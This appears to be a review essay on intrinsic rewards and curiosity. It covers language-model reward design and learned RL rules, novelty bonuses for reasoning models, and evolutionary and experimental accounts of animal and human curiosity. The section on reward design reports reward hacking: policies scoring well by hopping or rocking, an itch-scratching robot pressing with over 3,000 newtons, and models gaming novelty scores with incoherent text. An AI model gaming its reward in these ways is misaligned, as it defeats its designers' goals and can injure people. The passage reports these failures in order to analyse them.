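The best-known method of recent years, Eureka, appeared in 2023 and uses a language model to write the reward. From a description of the task and the code of the simulated environment, the model writes several candidate rewards as short programs. A separate agent trains with each candidate. The language model is then given the best candidate's results, including how each part of that reward changed during training, and writes an improved version.

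*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) shows one round of this for a robot arm that must press a button. The language model wrote eight rewards. After a million steps of training, the agent with the best reward succeeded 89% of the time, and the agent with the worst never succeeded.

The study traces this procedure back to Singh and colleagues and shares their formal goal. The language model reduces the number of trials. Singh and colleagues tested about 54,000 rewards for the Boxes world, while the recent methods often train only a few dozen agents. The language model can suggest rewards that might help a robot press a button, such as a reward for moving its hand closer. In the earlier experiments, people had to supply such ideas.

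According to *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), Eureka's rewards reached the level of human experts in 83% of 29 environments. The original version used GPT-4 and, according to *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025), relied on an existing measure of success, so a designer still has to supply the objective reward.

Many groups have since added refinements, most of which seem to make little difference. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six methods with equal amounts of training. One called REvolve did best overall, and the others performed much alike. Of 30 design choices tested separately, only four clearly helped, including giving the language model a summary of the results and showing it its last few attempts. Extra rounds of revision helped less and less, probably because the language model mostly adjusted the weights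 in its reward function and rarely changed the function's structure. The researchers then ran a small search over the design choices, which produced two methods that ranked first and second across 21 tasks.

Higher scores did not always mean better behaviour. On a set of tasks for humanoid robots, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. Two simple scripts earned about as much by hopping backwards and rocking on the spot. A robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. These failures come from flaws in the objective rewards, which the optimal reward problem takes as given. A better search for agent rewards does not fix those flaws and may exploit them more thoroughly.

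The theory predicts that the benefit shrinks as the agent learning from the reward gets stronger. A stronger language model, however, should write better rewards, which would increase the benefit. Recent experiments have mainly changed the language model, not the agent. *RF-Agent* (2026) reran Eureka with GPT-4o and a smaller version of that model, and *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) used GPT-6 Astra, with only two rounds of two candidates each.

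Researchers could test the prediction by giving the same written rewards to a series of learners, from weak to strong, and measuring how much better each one did than with the plain objective reward. No such experiment seems to have been published. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* kept the training budgets equal to make the methods comparable, so it does not test the prediction.

### Learning the whole learning rule

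Researchers can search for a good reward by measuring how well the agents trained on it perform, and they can search for the rule agents use to learn from reward in the same way. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh et al. (2020) found such a rule using only toy worlds, and it worked to some extent on Atari games.

The current version is DiscoRL, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2025 (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, *disco rl*). Ordinary learning rules are equations written by people. DiscoRL replaces the equation with a neural network, the meta-network, which receives an agent's rewards and predictions and determines how its policy and predictions should change. The agents also make some predictions whose meaning nobody fixes in advance, so the search can find what is worth predicting.

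The discovery process resembles the search for a lifetime reward, but on a much larger scale. Hundreds of agents learn in parallel, each in its own environment, all using the same meta-network. The researchers measure how well the agents do and use the gradient to adjust the meta-network. The updates it produces are random at first but gradually become an effective way to learn.

Oh and colleagues discovered one rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and tested it on two other collections of environments, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added those collections to the training set and discovered a second rule, Disco103. They tested both rules on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which neither rule had encountered. DiscoRL matched or beat the best existing methods on several benchmarks, and it improved as the training set grew. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language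 Models* (2026) instead searches for learning rules with language models that write them as programs.

A learned rule can do everything an intrinsic reward does, because an intrinsic reward influences a policy only by changing its updates, and the rule controls those updates directly. The designer's score still comes from the objective reward. However, a learned rule is harder to interpret than an intrinsic reward. Some of DiscoRL's learned predictions anticipated large rewards and changes in how random the policy would be, but nobody can identify a preference for novelty by inspecting the meta-network, as they can by inspecting a reward's weight on inverse recency.

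DiscoRL also worked for agents with many more parameters and much more data than those used to discover it, so it can still help larger learners. But this doesn't test the theory's prediction, because a larger network that starts from random weights still has nearly everything to learn, and DiscoRL was compared with other learning rules rather than with a learner that needs no help.

The rule may also depend on the conditions under which it was discovered. During Disco103's training, each agent learned in its own environment. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) examines the case where several agents cooperate and learn at the same time, so each agent's progress changes the task for its teammates.

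### Paying language models for novelty

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models to reason. The model writes several answers to a problem, a checker scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. As with the reward network, training can't start if none of the answers is correct. The model may also settle on one style of solution and stop trying others.

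One response is a bonus for novelty. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists more than a dozen such methods and related ways to encourage exploration. Some reward the model for being less certain of its next word, and others for giving answers that differ in meaning from the rest.

The main difficulty is deciding what counts as new. An agent in a grid can count its visits to a square, but a language model almost never writes the same long answer twice. *ExTra* (2026) converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measures how far apart the lists are. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses the model's own internal activity. It averages that activity over the answer to get a vector $h$ and sets the bonus to

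$$h^\top \Sigma^{-1} h,$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how the vectors for all the answers to the same problem are spread out. An answer gets a large bonus if its vector points in a direction that few others share. In the simplest case, where the answers fall into a few unrelated directions, an answer that shares its direction with $n-1$ others gets a bonus roughly proportional to $1/n$. The formula therefore extends the old bonuses based on counting to things that never repeat exactly. *Rubric Curriculum RL* gives this bonus a weight of 0.1 next to the main reward, and adds another for usefulness, inspired by theories that treat learning as compression.

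Language models have a version of the problem that the dark room posed for a curious agent, because nonsense is always surprising. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that a model can raise its word-level novelty score by writing incoherent text. It considers measures of whole chains of reasoning more meaningful, but says it is still an open question whether they reliably capture the novelty that matters.

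*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) avoids this by giving the bonus only to correct answers. It gives each answer a surprise score based on how improbable its most unexpected words are under a fixed earlier copy of the model, then compares the scores of correct answers to the same problem. Suppose three correct answers score 2, 3 and 4. These scores are −1.22, 0 and 1.22 standard deviations from their mean. The paper multiplies these values by 0.1 and adds them to the reward of 1 for a correct answer, so the totals are about 0.88, 1 and 1.12. In small pilot runs, a bonus for uncertainty did as well as this one but was less stable, and some variants of it did worse than no bonus.

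This makes the bonus safer but limits what it can do. It can keep a model from abandoning unusual methods that work, but it can't help the model find its first correct answer to a problem. Novelty bonuses did help agents in mazes reach their first success.

Some intrinsic rewards in this field do not concern novelty. Developers often reward a model for putting its reasoning and its answer between the right markers, so that the checker can find them. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) classes this formatting reward as intrinsic in the sense of Singh and colleagues. A reward for correct answers would be enough to define the best policy, but the formatting reward helps the model learn that policy.

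No one has reported testing whether stronger language models gain less from a novelty bonus. The comparison would be harder to interpret than it was in the corridors. A model that already solves 95% of a set of problems can gain at most five percentage points, so the benefit would have to shrink on that set regardless of why the bonus helps. Developers also tend to give stronger models harder problems, on which they again produce few correct answers and may need as much help as before. A more informative experiment would give each model problems that it solves equally often, say one time in ten, and test whether stronger models still gain as much from the bonus. If they do, the bonus is probably making up for a weakness in the training method that a stronger model does not remove.

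## Why would evolution reward finding things out, and not only food and offspring?

Natural selection favours animals that leave many descendants. An animal that understood its world perfectly would do best if it wanted only descendants, but one that misjudges what its actions lead to can leave more descendants if it also wants some of the things that usually lead to them, such as food and perhaps knowledge. Animals might explore only because they learn during their own lives that it leads to food, so we first need evidence that evolution gave them a desire to explore at all.

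### Hull's theory and the animals that did not fit it

In the 1940s the psychologist Clark Hull argued that all behaviour comes from bodily needs or from learned associations with them. A need such as hunger creates a drive, and whatever the animal does just before the drive falls becomes a stronger habit. In his theory, relieving a need is the only primary reward, and anything that regularly precedes the relief becomes a secondary reward.

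Hull's theory could explain curiosity as a learned liking, since a rat that has often found food by exploring might come to like exploring. But the rat would need time to learn this, and the liking should fade once exploring stopped leading to food. Singh and colleagues report that both predictions failed. They point out that babies explore early, and they cite experiments in which the chance to explore kept its appeal without any further pairing with food.

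The idea that exploration is innate is older than Hull's theory. Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019) quote the psychologist Robert Woodworth, who in 1918 counted exploration as part of our "native equipment". The best-known evidence came later, from Harry Harlow's rhesus monkeys. In a 1950 paper, Harlow described monkeys that worked for hours on mechanical puzzles for no reward, and proposed that they had a drive to manipulate things. According to Macmillan's *Brain Maintenance*, Harlow and R. A. Butler found in 1954 that monkeys in a dim room would solve puzzles to open a door and look into the next room. A toy train attracted them more than a bowl of fruit. (The reward was only a view in both cases, so this doesn't mean that monkeys would rather have a train than eat.)

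Daniel Berlyne, who studied curiosity, concluded that exploration was unlikely to derive from hunger, thirst, sex or the fear of pain. Everyone in this debate accepted that exploring helps animals survive, but they disagreed about whether animals explore because exploring has benefited them in their own lives or because it benefited their ancestors.

### Twenty rats and an electrified grid

H. W. Nissen's original experiment is weaker evidence than one might expect for a finding psychologists often mention, that rats will cross an electrified grid to explore somewhere new. Warden (1931) reprinted the study in *Animal Motivation*, a collection of studies that used the same grid to measure hunger, thirst and other drives.

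Nissen tested 20 male rats for 20 minutes each, taking them straight from cages with plenty of food and water. A maze of alleys beyond the grid contained wood shavings, wooden blocks, corks and a rubber mat. Each time a rat crossed the grid, it could explore for about ten seconds before Nissen took it out to start again.

The rats crossed 120 times in all. Every rat crossed at least once, but 11 of them crossed four times or fewer, and a single rat crossed 23 times. The total fell from 48 in the first five minutes to 20 in the last five. Nissen compared these rats with males of the same age from the other studies:

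| What was beyond the grid | Condition of the rats | Average crossings per rat |
|---|---|---|
| Maze with objects | Fed and watered | 6.0 |
| Food | Not hungry | 2.7 |
| Water | Not thirsty | 3.7 |
| Small empty compartment | At their most sexually active | 2.95 |

So rats would cross a few times for almost nothing, and the maze added two or three crossings. The differences were 1.4 to 2.6 times their standard errors, and Nissen acknowledged they were not fully reliable.

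The rats also knew something about the maze, because Nissen had let each one in twice before the test. He did this because, in preliminary trials, rats that had never been inside often didn't try to cross. The tested rats therefore endured shocks to return to a place they had barely started to explore, which isn't quite the same as enduring them to find out what is on the other side.

Nissen also considered an explanation much like Hull's, in which hunger makes a young animal move about, this leads it to new places and to food, and novelty becomes attractive by association. The experiment can't exclude this, because the rats were six months old and already had plenty of time to learn the association. The case against Hull therefore rests mainly on the other findings, that exploration starts very early and doesn't need food to sustain it.

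### Why not want only offspring?

If evolution built in a desire to explore, we need to explain why it would build in any desire other than one for offspring. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, ask why a rational creature would want anything except offspring, since it could treat food as a means to having them. People clearly do want other things. They readily give up expected offspring to get them, and fertility fell as incomes rose.

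Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, give an answer that runs as follows:

1. Selection favours creatures whose choices lead to the most descendants.
2. A creature that drew the right conclusions from everything it noticed would make those choices if it wanted only descendants. A separate desire for food could only tip some of its choices the wrong way.
3. Real creatures draw some wrong conclusions, and evolution cannot easily correct all of them.
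4. Evolution can partly make up for the errors by making a creature like certain actions for their own sake.

The second step is much like the earlier result that an unbounded agent gains nothing from a designed reward. The third needs defending, since evolution might have produced better-informed animals instead. Samuelson and Swinkels reply that tastes are much easier to evolve than knowledge. If some animals like carrots slightly more than others, selection can favour them, however complicated the way carrots lead to healthy offspring. An animal that understood vitamin A would need a far more elaborate brain. People seem to have some innate knowledge of grammar, but a fairly complete description of basic grammar takes only a couple of dozen pages, while even our present knowledge of nutrition would fill thousands.

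Their model makes the argument precise. A creature can accept or refuse an option, such as a chance to eat. It survives to reproduce with probability $p$ if it accepts and $q$ if it refuses. The true difference is $\Delta = p - q$, and the creature's estimate of it is $\delta$. Suppose that reproducing is worth 1 to the creature, and that eating is worth an extra $y$ whatever happens afterwards. It then eats if $y + \delta > 0$. The value of $y$ that leads to the most reproduction satisfies

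$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta \mid \delta = -y] = 0.$$

The creature should be undecided exactly when eating and not eating are equally good on average. If it judges such cases correctly without any liking for food, the best $y$ is zero.

In one example, the creature can see exactly what its chance of reproducing is if it eats, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally common. Its chance if it doesn't eat is always 1/3, but it doesn't know this and relies on a hunch, which is a random number between 0 and 1. When the two options look equally good to it, its chance if it eats is 1/2 on average, which is better than 1/3, so it ought to eat. The best value of $y$, its liking for food, is 1/3, which raises its overall chance of reproducing from 50% to about 52.5%. Knowing the true figure of 1/3 would raise that chance to about 55.6%, so the liking for food only partly makes up for the missing fact.

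The best reward for an action therefore depends on how much of the action's value the creature overlooks in close decisions, not on how valuable the action is. A creature that likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it needs no separate reward for courtship. But moths seem to be drawn to light itself, presumably because they can't work out the benefits of meeting other moths there.

Samuelson and Swinkels write mostly about food, sex and danger, but the argument extends to exploration. The benefits of exploring often come late, and an animal can't list them in advance, so it could easily undervalue exploring, though the model alone does not imply that it will. An animal that overestimated what it would find would do better with a dislike of exploring. Anyone who uses this theory to explain curiosity therefore has to show that animals tend to undervalue exploring.

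### Snakes and mushrooms

The same theory explains some fears. Samuelson and Swinkels ask why many people fear snakes but few fear mushrooms, though both can be deadly and both can be good to eat. In their example, a trip through a snake-infested swamp carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a bite, which is always fatal, and otherwise the traveller notices nothing. A meal of poisonous mushrooms has a 2 in 1,000 chance of killing the eater and otherwise makes them very ill.

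One meal of the mushrooms is twice as dangerous as one trip through the swamp. Suppose someone wrongly believes both are safe and plans to make a habit of them. After one bad meal they will almost certainly be alive and know to avoid the mushrooms, so their total risk of death from them is about 0.2%. Nothing corrects their mistake about the swamp, so they keep going back. Their chance of surviving 1,000 trips is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%, which makes their risk of death about 63%.

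Evolution should therefore make people afraid of dangers that can kill them before they discover their error. The fear should persist even when someone tells them that this swamp is safe, since it exists to override such mistaken beliefs. Evolution need not make them afraid to experiment with the mushrooms. An animal that explored everything with equal enthusiasm would soon die, so if evolution rewards exploration in general, we should expect it to add fears like that of the swamp.

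### What ancestors knew and the animal does not

An animal could in principle learn for itself what is good for it, but if it cared only about descendants, it would have too few of them to learn from. Samuelson and Swinkels attribute this point to an earlier paper by Arthur Robson (2001), in which animals must learn things like which local foods are most nourishing.

If one diet leads to an average of 2 surviving young per season and another to 2.2, with the usual random variation in such counts (a Poisson distribution), the difference would equal two standard errors only after about 420 seasons on each diet. An animal that enjoys protein can tell the diets apart at the first meal. Robson's problem is much like that of the agents in the Boxes world, where food alone gave too little feedback in a short life.

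Rayo and Robson divide the relevant knowledge between evolution and the animal. Over many generations, evolution has in effect registered facts that stay the same, for instance that fatty food is a vital source of energy. The animal can see local facts, such as where the food is today. If it knew both kinds, evolution could make it want only offspring. Evolution could also reward it for exactly the right action in every possible situation, but the animal would then be an automaton with an immense list of instructions. (Sorg's reward of 0 for the prescribed action and −1 for all others does the same thing.)

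Between these extremes, evolution can build its own knowledge into the animal's desires and leave the rest to the animal. Under certain mathematical conditions, Rayo and Robson prove that the following reward leads to the best choice given both kinds of knowledge:

$$U = y + \alpha(x, s)$$

Here $y$ is now the number of offspring, adjusted for quality, and $x$ is the animal's action. The extra term $\alpha$, which depends on the information $s$ available to evolution, is a liking for the action itself.

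For example, suppose that local conditions suggest three hours of feeding a day, but that occasional famines, which the animal has never experienced, make five hours best. Let its fitness fall by half the square of any departure from the best number of hours. Left to itself, the animal aims to maximise $-(x-3)^2/2$ and feeds for three hours. If each hour of feeding also brings a reward of 2, it maximises

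$$-\frac{(x-3)^2}{2} + 2x,$$

which is highest at $x = 5$. If local conditions later suggest one hour, the same reward leads to three. Evolution doesn't need to know the local conditions, and the animal doesn't need to know about famines. We could replace feeding with exploring throughout, and have an animal that sees no reason to look around but whose ancestors often benefited from doing so.

Rayo and Robson's result is more optimistic than that of Samuelson and Swinkels, whose creature still makes mistakes with the best possible desires. The two models assume different defects. Rayo and Robson's animal lacks some facts but reasons correctly from those it has. Samuelson and Swinkels' creature applies one rule to all its evidence, reliable or not, and a single desire cannot correct every resulting error. Real animals probably have both defects, so it seems safer to expect their desires to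 help overall but mislead them fairly often.

A useful desire may also need to change over time. Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, treat happiness as a tool for ranking actions. In their model, the best tool measures success against a benchmark that keeps adjusting, so happiness always drifts back to its long-term average. They derive habits and comparisons with other people from this. The adjusting benchmark might also help explain why a discovery stops being exciting, although inverse recency and other novelty rewards fade specifically because the agent has just been there.

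### Poor information is not poor planning

These economic models concern a different limit from the one in Sorg's corridor experiments, so they don't further support those experiments. The creatures in Samuelson and Swinkels's model and in Rayo and Robson's have poor information or misread it, but they always choose the option with the highest expected reward, given what they believe. The agent in the corridors with a visible worm learned a correct map and still did badly, because it could not plan far enough ahead.

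The caterpillar in the earlier example hatched on a weed near a bush that has a one in ten chance of being better. If checking the bush means missing one meal and a better bush provides 20 extra meals, checking gains the caterpillar $0.1 \times 20 - 1 = 1$ meal on average.

One caterpillar plans perfectly but believes that the bush is better only one time in a hundred. It expects to lose 0.8 of a meal by checking, so it stays. Another knows the correct odds but plans only three steps ahead, and the bush is ten steps away. It foresees what it would lose by leaving but not what it could gain, so it stays too. A reward for exploring could get either caterpillar to move, whereas correct odds would help only the first and deeper planning only the second.

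The two also need different rewards. A reward of more than 0.8 of a meal for reaching the bush would be enough for the first. The second would never foresee that reward, so it needs one it can collect within three steps, such as a reward for each new leaf it crosses.

Sorg's term "bounded agent" covers both caterpillars. An unbounded agent must plan without limit and also start with the right expectations about its world, so a Bayes-optimal learner with a bad prior is still bounded and can benefit from a curiosity reward. An animal's curiosity is therefore weak evidence of which limit the curiosity makes up for. The economic theory would explain curiosity just as well if animals turned out to be excellent planners.

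### How direct is the link to fitness?

Singh and colleagues interpret their simulations as support for the continuum described earlier, where intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in how directly the rewarded behaviour leads to evolutionary success. In the Boxes world, a single search determined the rewards for both eating and opening boxes, and the agent learned from both in the same way.

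This seems right as a claim about where rewards come from. But on Samuelson and Swinkels' account, how strong a reward should be depends on what the animal overlooks, not on how direct the link is. Eating is near the direct end of the continuum, yet it still needs a strong reward because animals don't understand nutrition. Teichmann, Alonso and Broom point out in *A Reward-driven Model of Darwinian Fitness* that a general relationship between reward and fitness still needs to be established, although researchers who model behaviour often assume that bigger rewards mean more fitness.

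The continuum also doesn't replace the distinction that psychologists draw, which is about what a person wants. Singh and colleagues are explaining why evolution made the person want it. Someone who eats a peach because it is delicious is intrinsically motivated by Ryan and Deci's definition, because they are doing something enjoyable for its own sake, yet eating is at the extrinsic end of the continuum.

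### Do animals have a reward function at all?

All of this assumes that something in an animal's brain does what the reward function does in a simulation. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, doubt that evolution could have supplied a complete reward function. They accept that dedicated mechanisms exist for needs like hunger. But a hamburger is also worth less to someone nervous before an exam, and even less to a committed vegetarian. Singh and colleagues put the source of reward in the learner's "internal environment", but Juechems and Summerfield find it hard to count a person's moral convictions as part of any environment.

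Juechems and Summerfield instead propose a modern version of Hull's theory, in which an animal has target levels, or setpoints, and is rewarded for getting closer to them. Suppose an animal is three units short of water and one unit short of food. Its distance from its setpoints is $\sqrt{3^2 + 1^2}$, or 3.16. A unit of water reduces this to 2.24, and a unit of food reduces it only to 3, so water brings a reward of 0.93 and food 0.16. They suggest that people also acquire setpoints for things like financial stability and moral worth.

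A setpoint theory explains why the value of a thing changes with the animal's condition, which a fixed reward for food does not. The optimal reward framework can also allow for this, since the rewards in Hungry-Thirsty already depended on hunger and thirst. Curiosity is harder for a setpoint theory to explain. Nissen's rats had food, water and room to exercise, and some still crossed the grid repeatedly. The theory would need a target for novelty or knowledge, and we would then have to ask why rats evolved to have that target. The arguments about poor information and poor planning apply to setpoints as much as to rewards.

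Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, question the idea that evolution is a designer with an objective. They argue that evolution imposes only a minimal test, survival to reproductive age, which very different creatures can pass. Suppose that 20 meals are enough to reproduce. A creature whose reward leads it to 30 meals then passes just as well as one whose reward leads it to 50.

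Taken literally, the criticism goes too far, since an animal with four surviving young contributes more to the next generation than one with two. Singh and colleagues also need to assume only that some rewards do better than others. But the criticism does weaken any argument that curiosity must be optimal because it exists. Curiosity could be merely good enough, or a side effect of something else that selection favoured.

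Hamidi and Deacon also suggest that patterns of neural activity may compete and be copied in the brain during a single life, in a kind of natural selection. If some of those patterns acted as reward functions, the account of Singh and colleagues could apply within one lifetime. A desire to explore would then be neither wholly innate nor learned in the way Hull described. Hamidi and Deacon admit these mechanisms are hypothetical.

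The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, argues that the theory gives reward two roles that are hard to combine. Reward has to be a simple signal that the brain can learn from, and it also has to be what the creature is ultimately trying to get. Innate signals from food, sex and pain can fill the first role. But if they also filled the second, a scientist would pursue truth only for the sake of the signals it led to, and the ideal life would consist of pressing a button that produced them. Goals such as proving a theorem fit the second role better, but people acquire such goals, and it is hard to explain how they learn what to want unless they are already aiming at something.

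De Font-Reaulx's solution is to separate the reward signal from the value that the mind tries to maximise. Reward signals are evidence about how valuable things are, much as signals from the eye are evidence about how far away things are. Someone who wants a doughnut, reads that it contains 600 calories and then wants it less has revised their estimate of its value. A button that produced the signal directly would be like an optical illusion, which people can discount once they know the cause.

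On this view, the pleasure of finding something out is evidence that finding things out is worthwhile. De Font-Reaulx rejects a strict division between terminal and instrumental value, since every motive aims at the same underlying quantity. The pleasure could still lead someone to investigate a question when they foresee no other gain, which is the behaviour the division was meant to capture. The weak point is the underlying quantity. De Font-Reaulx defines it by its role in motivation and allows that nothing in the world need correspond to it, so it is hard to say what would make an estimate of it wrong.

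Samuelson and Swinkels give similar practical advice without using that quantity. If evolution shaped desires to make up for bad information, a strong desire is a sign either that the action was a very good idea in the past or that people have usually judged it poorly. They think a pregnant woman has some reason to trust her cravings, even if she can't explain them, but that people should resist the urge to put on 20 pounds of fat before winter, because the risk of starvation has fallen.

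## Is limited planning the best explanation of curiosity in animals and people?

Limited planning is a plausible explanation of curiosity, but the evidence doesn't show that it is the best one. People and several other species will give something up for information they cannot use, which suggests that they want it for its own sake. People are also more curious about things they expect to need, and they sometimes keep looking at new things that teach them nothing useful. A built-in taste for knowledge would explain much of this. But being able to plan only a short way ahead is just one of several limits that could make such a taste useful, and none of the experiments below measured how far ahead the subjects could plan.

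### The hypothesis and its predictions

The strongest version of the hypothesis starts from the fact that no animal can calculate what a piece of knowledge is worth. To do so, it would have to imagine every situation in which the knowledge might matter, how likely each one is, and what it would do there with and without the knowledge. Even when a robot has a well-defined map to draw, finding the best way to explore is intractable in general, according to Lopes and Montesano's *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014). But if knowledge was usually worth the effort of getting it, natural selection would have favored animals that liked finding things out, even though they couldn't work out the value of knowledge in each case.

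Suppose that learning the layout of a valley uses as much energy as an animal gets from one meal. The knowledge could matter in 500 situations, such as a drought, a flood or an escape from a predator. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of arising and would make the knowledge worth six meals. On average, the knowledge is worth 500 × 0.001 × 6 = 3 meals. An animal that can think through only ten of the situations values it at 0.06 of a meal, so it stays where it is. It would go if exploring itself brought a reward worth more than 0.94 of a meal.

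If this is why we are curious, four things should follow:

- Curiosity should persist where it does not pay, because a taste does not check each case.
- It should suit the conditions in which our ancestors lived, and misfire in some modern ones.
- It should come with an aversion to what cannot be learned. An animal that liked all novelty equally could spend its life watching leaves move in the wind.
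- It should help most at middling levels of planning ability, as the inverse-recency reward did in the corridors with a visible worm.

Only the prediction about middling planners is specific to the limited-planning explanation, because curiosity that made up for a wrong model or a short life would persist and misfire in much the same way.

### Paying for news that changes nothing

In many theories of decision-making, information is worth only what you gain by using it. *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty* gives the example of a clairvoyant who charges $100 to reveal whether share prices will rise. You should pay only if you expect to make more than $100 from the answer.

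People and monkeys break this rule. In *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards*, Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 565 people choose repeatedly between two gambles. Each gamble showed four stacks of coins, and the person would win one of them at random. For some gambles, a cue revealed the winning stack in advance. The instructions made clear that the cue could not affect the winnings, but people still chose the gamble with the cue 69% of the time. On average they would give up one cent for it, or 17% of their expected winnings. Four monkeys did a similar task for juice, and one that the researchers describe in detail gave up 16%.

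The price people paid for the cue rose with uncertainty, as it should if they wanted to learn the outcome. But they still paid 0.72 cents when the outcome was already certain, compared with 1.06 cents when it was uncertain, so about two-thirds of the price seems to have had little to do with curiosity about the outcome. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues suggest that some people wanted confirmation that the money would reach their accounts.

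In recordings from the monkeys' lateral habenula, an evolutionarily ancient brain structure, many neurons tracked the combined value of the juice and the information on offer. When the researchers passed a weak current through the structure, the monkeys' choices shifted as if the offer had lost some of its value. This fits what *The neural encoding of information prediction errors during non-instrumental information seeking* calls the "common currency" hypothesis, in which the brain handles information and ordinary rewards in overlapping ways. We can't tell from this whether the monkeys were born liking information or learned to like it, because the same system could also respond to learned rewards.

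*When knowledge hurts* reports that people will also accept pain for information they cannot use. In another experiment, adults risked an electric shock to learn the secret of a magic trick.

These results support the first prediction, but they don't show that the subjects planned badly. Even a planner that looks only two steps ahead can determine that the cue doesn't change the outcome, and it would refuse to pay for the cue if money were its only reward. The subjects' willingness to pay suggests that the information was itself rewarding, whatever limit made that reward useful in the past.

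### Starlings that choose less food

Starlings give up much more reward for information. Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, gave six starlings a choice between two options, each followed by a ten-second wait. One option delivered food half the time, but nothing during the wait showed whether food was coming. The other delivered food only a fifth of the time, but a signal at the start of the wait revealed the outcome. The birds chose the informative option on 99.9% of trials, giving up 60% of the food they could have had.

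The birds' preference for the informative option hardly changed when it delivered food only 10% of the time. At 5%, they still chose it on about three-quarters of trials, although with six birds this did not differ reliably from chance. They abandoned it only when it never delivered food. They understood the signals, since they strongly preferred the signal for certain food to the ones that meant an even chance. But when the signal came just before the outcome instead of earlier, they no longer chose the poorer option.

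Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this as a foraging rule that works in the wild. A bird that learns at once that its prey will escape can give up the chase without losing time on it. In the laboratory the bird has to wait anyway, but it values the option as if the wasted time did not count. This would be a good example of curiosity, or something like it, that works well in natural conditions but leads to poor choices in artificial ones.

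However, the argument leaves out the time a bird spends finding prey in the first place. Let $s$ be the average search time, $t$ the length of a full chase, and $p_I$ and $p_N$ the chances of success with and without early information. If the bird can abandon hopeless chases, the informative prey gives more food per second only when

$$p_I\,(s + t) > p_N\,(s + p_I\,t).$$

The time taken to eat the prey cancels out. If search time is zero ($s = 0$), the informative prey is always the better choice, however rarely the bird catches it. But if a chase takes ten seconds and the bird has a 20% chance of catching the informative prey and a 50% chance of catching the other, the informative prey is better only when the bird finds new prey within about 3.3 seconds. If the 20% chance falls to 10%, the limit is 1.25 seconds. Vasconcelos and colleagues assume that starlings ignore search time when they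 compare options. That would explain the preference, but it would also make the rule a poor one wherever prey is hard to find. So the birds' behaviour may reflect a crude method of valuing options more than a well-adapted preference for information.

### Curiosity that follows usefulness

Another explanation is that minds do estimate what information is worth, and that curiosity is how this estimate feels. The best evidence for this comes from Dubey and Griffiths's *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity*. They consider an agent that will encounter some things again and earn a reward each time it responds correctly. It cannot learn everything, so it should study whatever adds most to its future success.

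Let $h$ be the number of times the agent has met a thing, $\gamma$ how quickly it learns about that thing, and $p$ the chance that the thing will come up again. The agent's confidence is $1 - e^{-\gamma h}$, which rises quickly at first and then levels off. The gain from one more encounter is roughly

$$p\,\gamma\,e^{-\gamma h},$$

and Dubey and Griffiths propose that curiosity approximates this quantity. Its shape depends on the world. If everything is equally likely to come up again, $p$ is the same for all things and the newest are the most interesting. If familiar things are more likely to come up again, $p$ rises with $h$, and curiosity peaks at a confidence of about 63%. These are the values for $\gamma = 0.5$, with arbitrary units in each row:

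| | Never met | Met twice | Met six times |
|---|---|---|---|
| All things equally likely to return | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Familiar things likelier to return | 0 | 0.37 | 0.15 |

This could reconcile two older views, that people are most curious about what is new and that they are most curious about what they partly know.

To test the idea, Dubey and Griffiths showed 303 people 40 trivia questions and asked how confident and how curious they were about each. The participants could see any answer if they waited ten seconds for it. They then answered ten of the questions for eight cents each. One group knew that the ten would be chosen at random, while the other knew that the questions they had felt confident about were more likely to appear.

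In the group with the random selection, people were about 27 percentage points less likely to look at an answer they were sure of than at one they had no idea about. In the other group, people were most likely to look when they were moderately confident. People's curiosity therefore changed with what they expected to need. Before either group knew how the questions would be selected, both were most curious about questions they half knew, although the relationship between confidence and curiosity was weak. The formula gives this pattern for a world in which familiar things tend to return, and our ancestors probably lived in such a world.

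In a second experiment, 209 people had 30 guesses to practise three games, in which they had to discover sequences of one, three or six key presses. They then played one of the games for 25 cents. This is how they divided their guesses:

| Condition | Easy game | Medium game | Hard game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each game equally likely to count | 6.7 | 14.0 | 9.3 |
| The same, with more time to try the games first | 4.2 | 12.5 | 13.3 |
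| Hard game 80% likely to count | 4.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

The results fit the theory well, but they are weak evidence against terminal curiosity, because the participants had a financial reason to learn. In the trivia experiment, each answer had on average a one in four chance of being worth eight cents. Someone with no interest in trivia would still have a reason to look up the answers they did not know, and would look up different ones under the two selection rules. Dubey and Griffiths deliberately take no position on whether curiosity is terminal or instrumental, so they count both kinds of information-seeking.

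A purely instrumental theory has more trouble explaining why people pay for useless cues. Its defenders can reply that people misjudge how useful information will be. Dubey and Griffiths say that an agent with limited computing power can only approximate the chance that it will need something, and so may become curious about things of no use. They call British detective shows "the donuts of curiosity". Knowing who the murderer was would be very useful if someone in your own circle had been killed, and good acting makes a fictional murder feel real.

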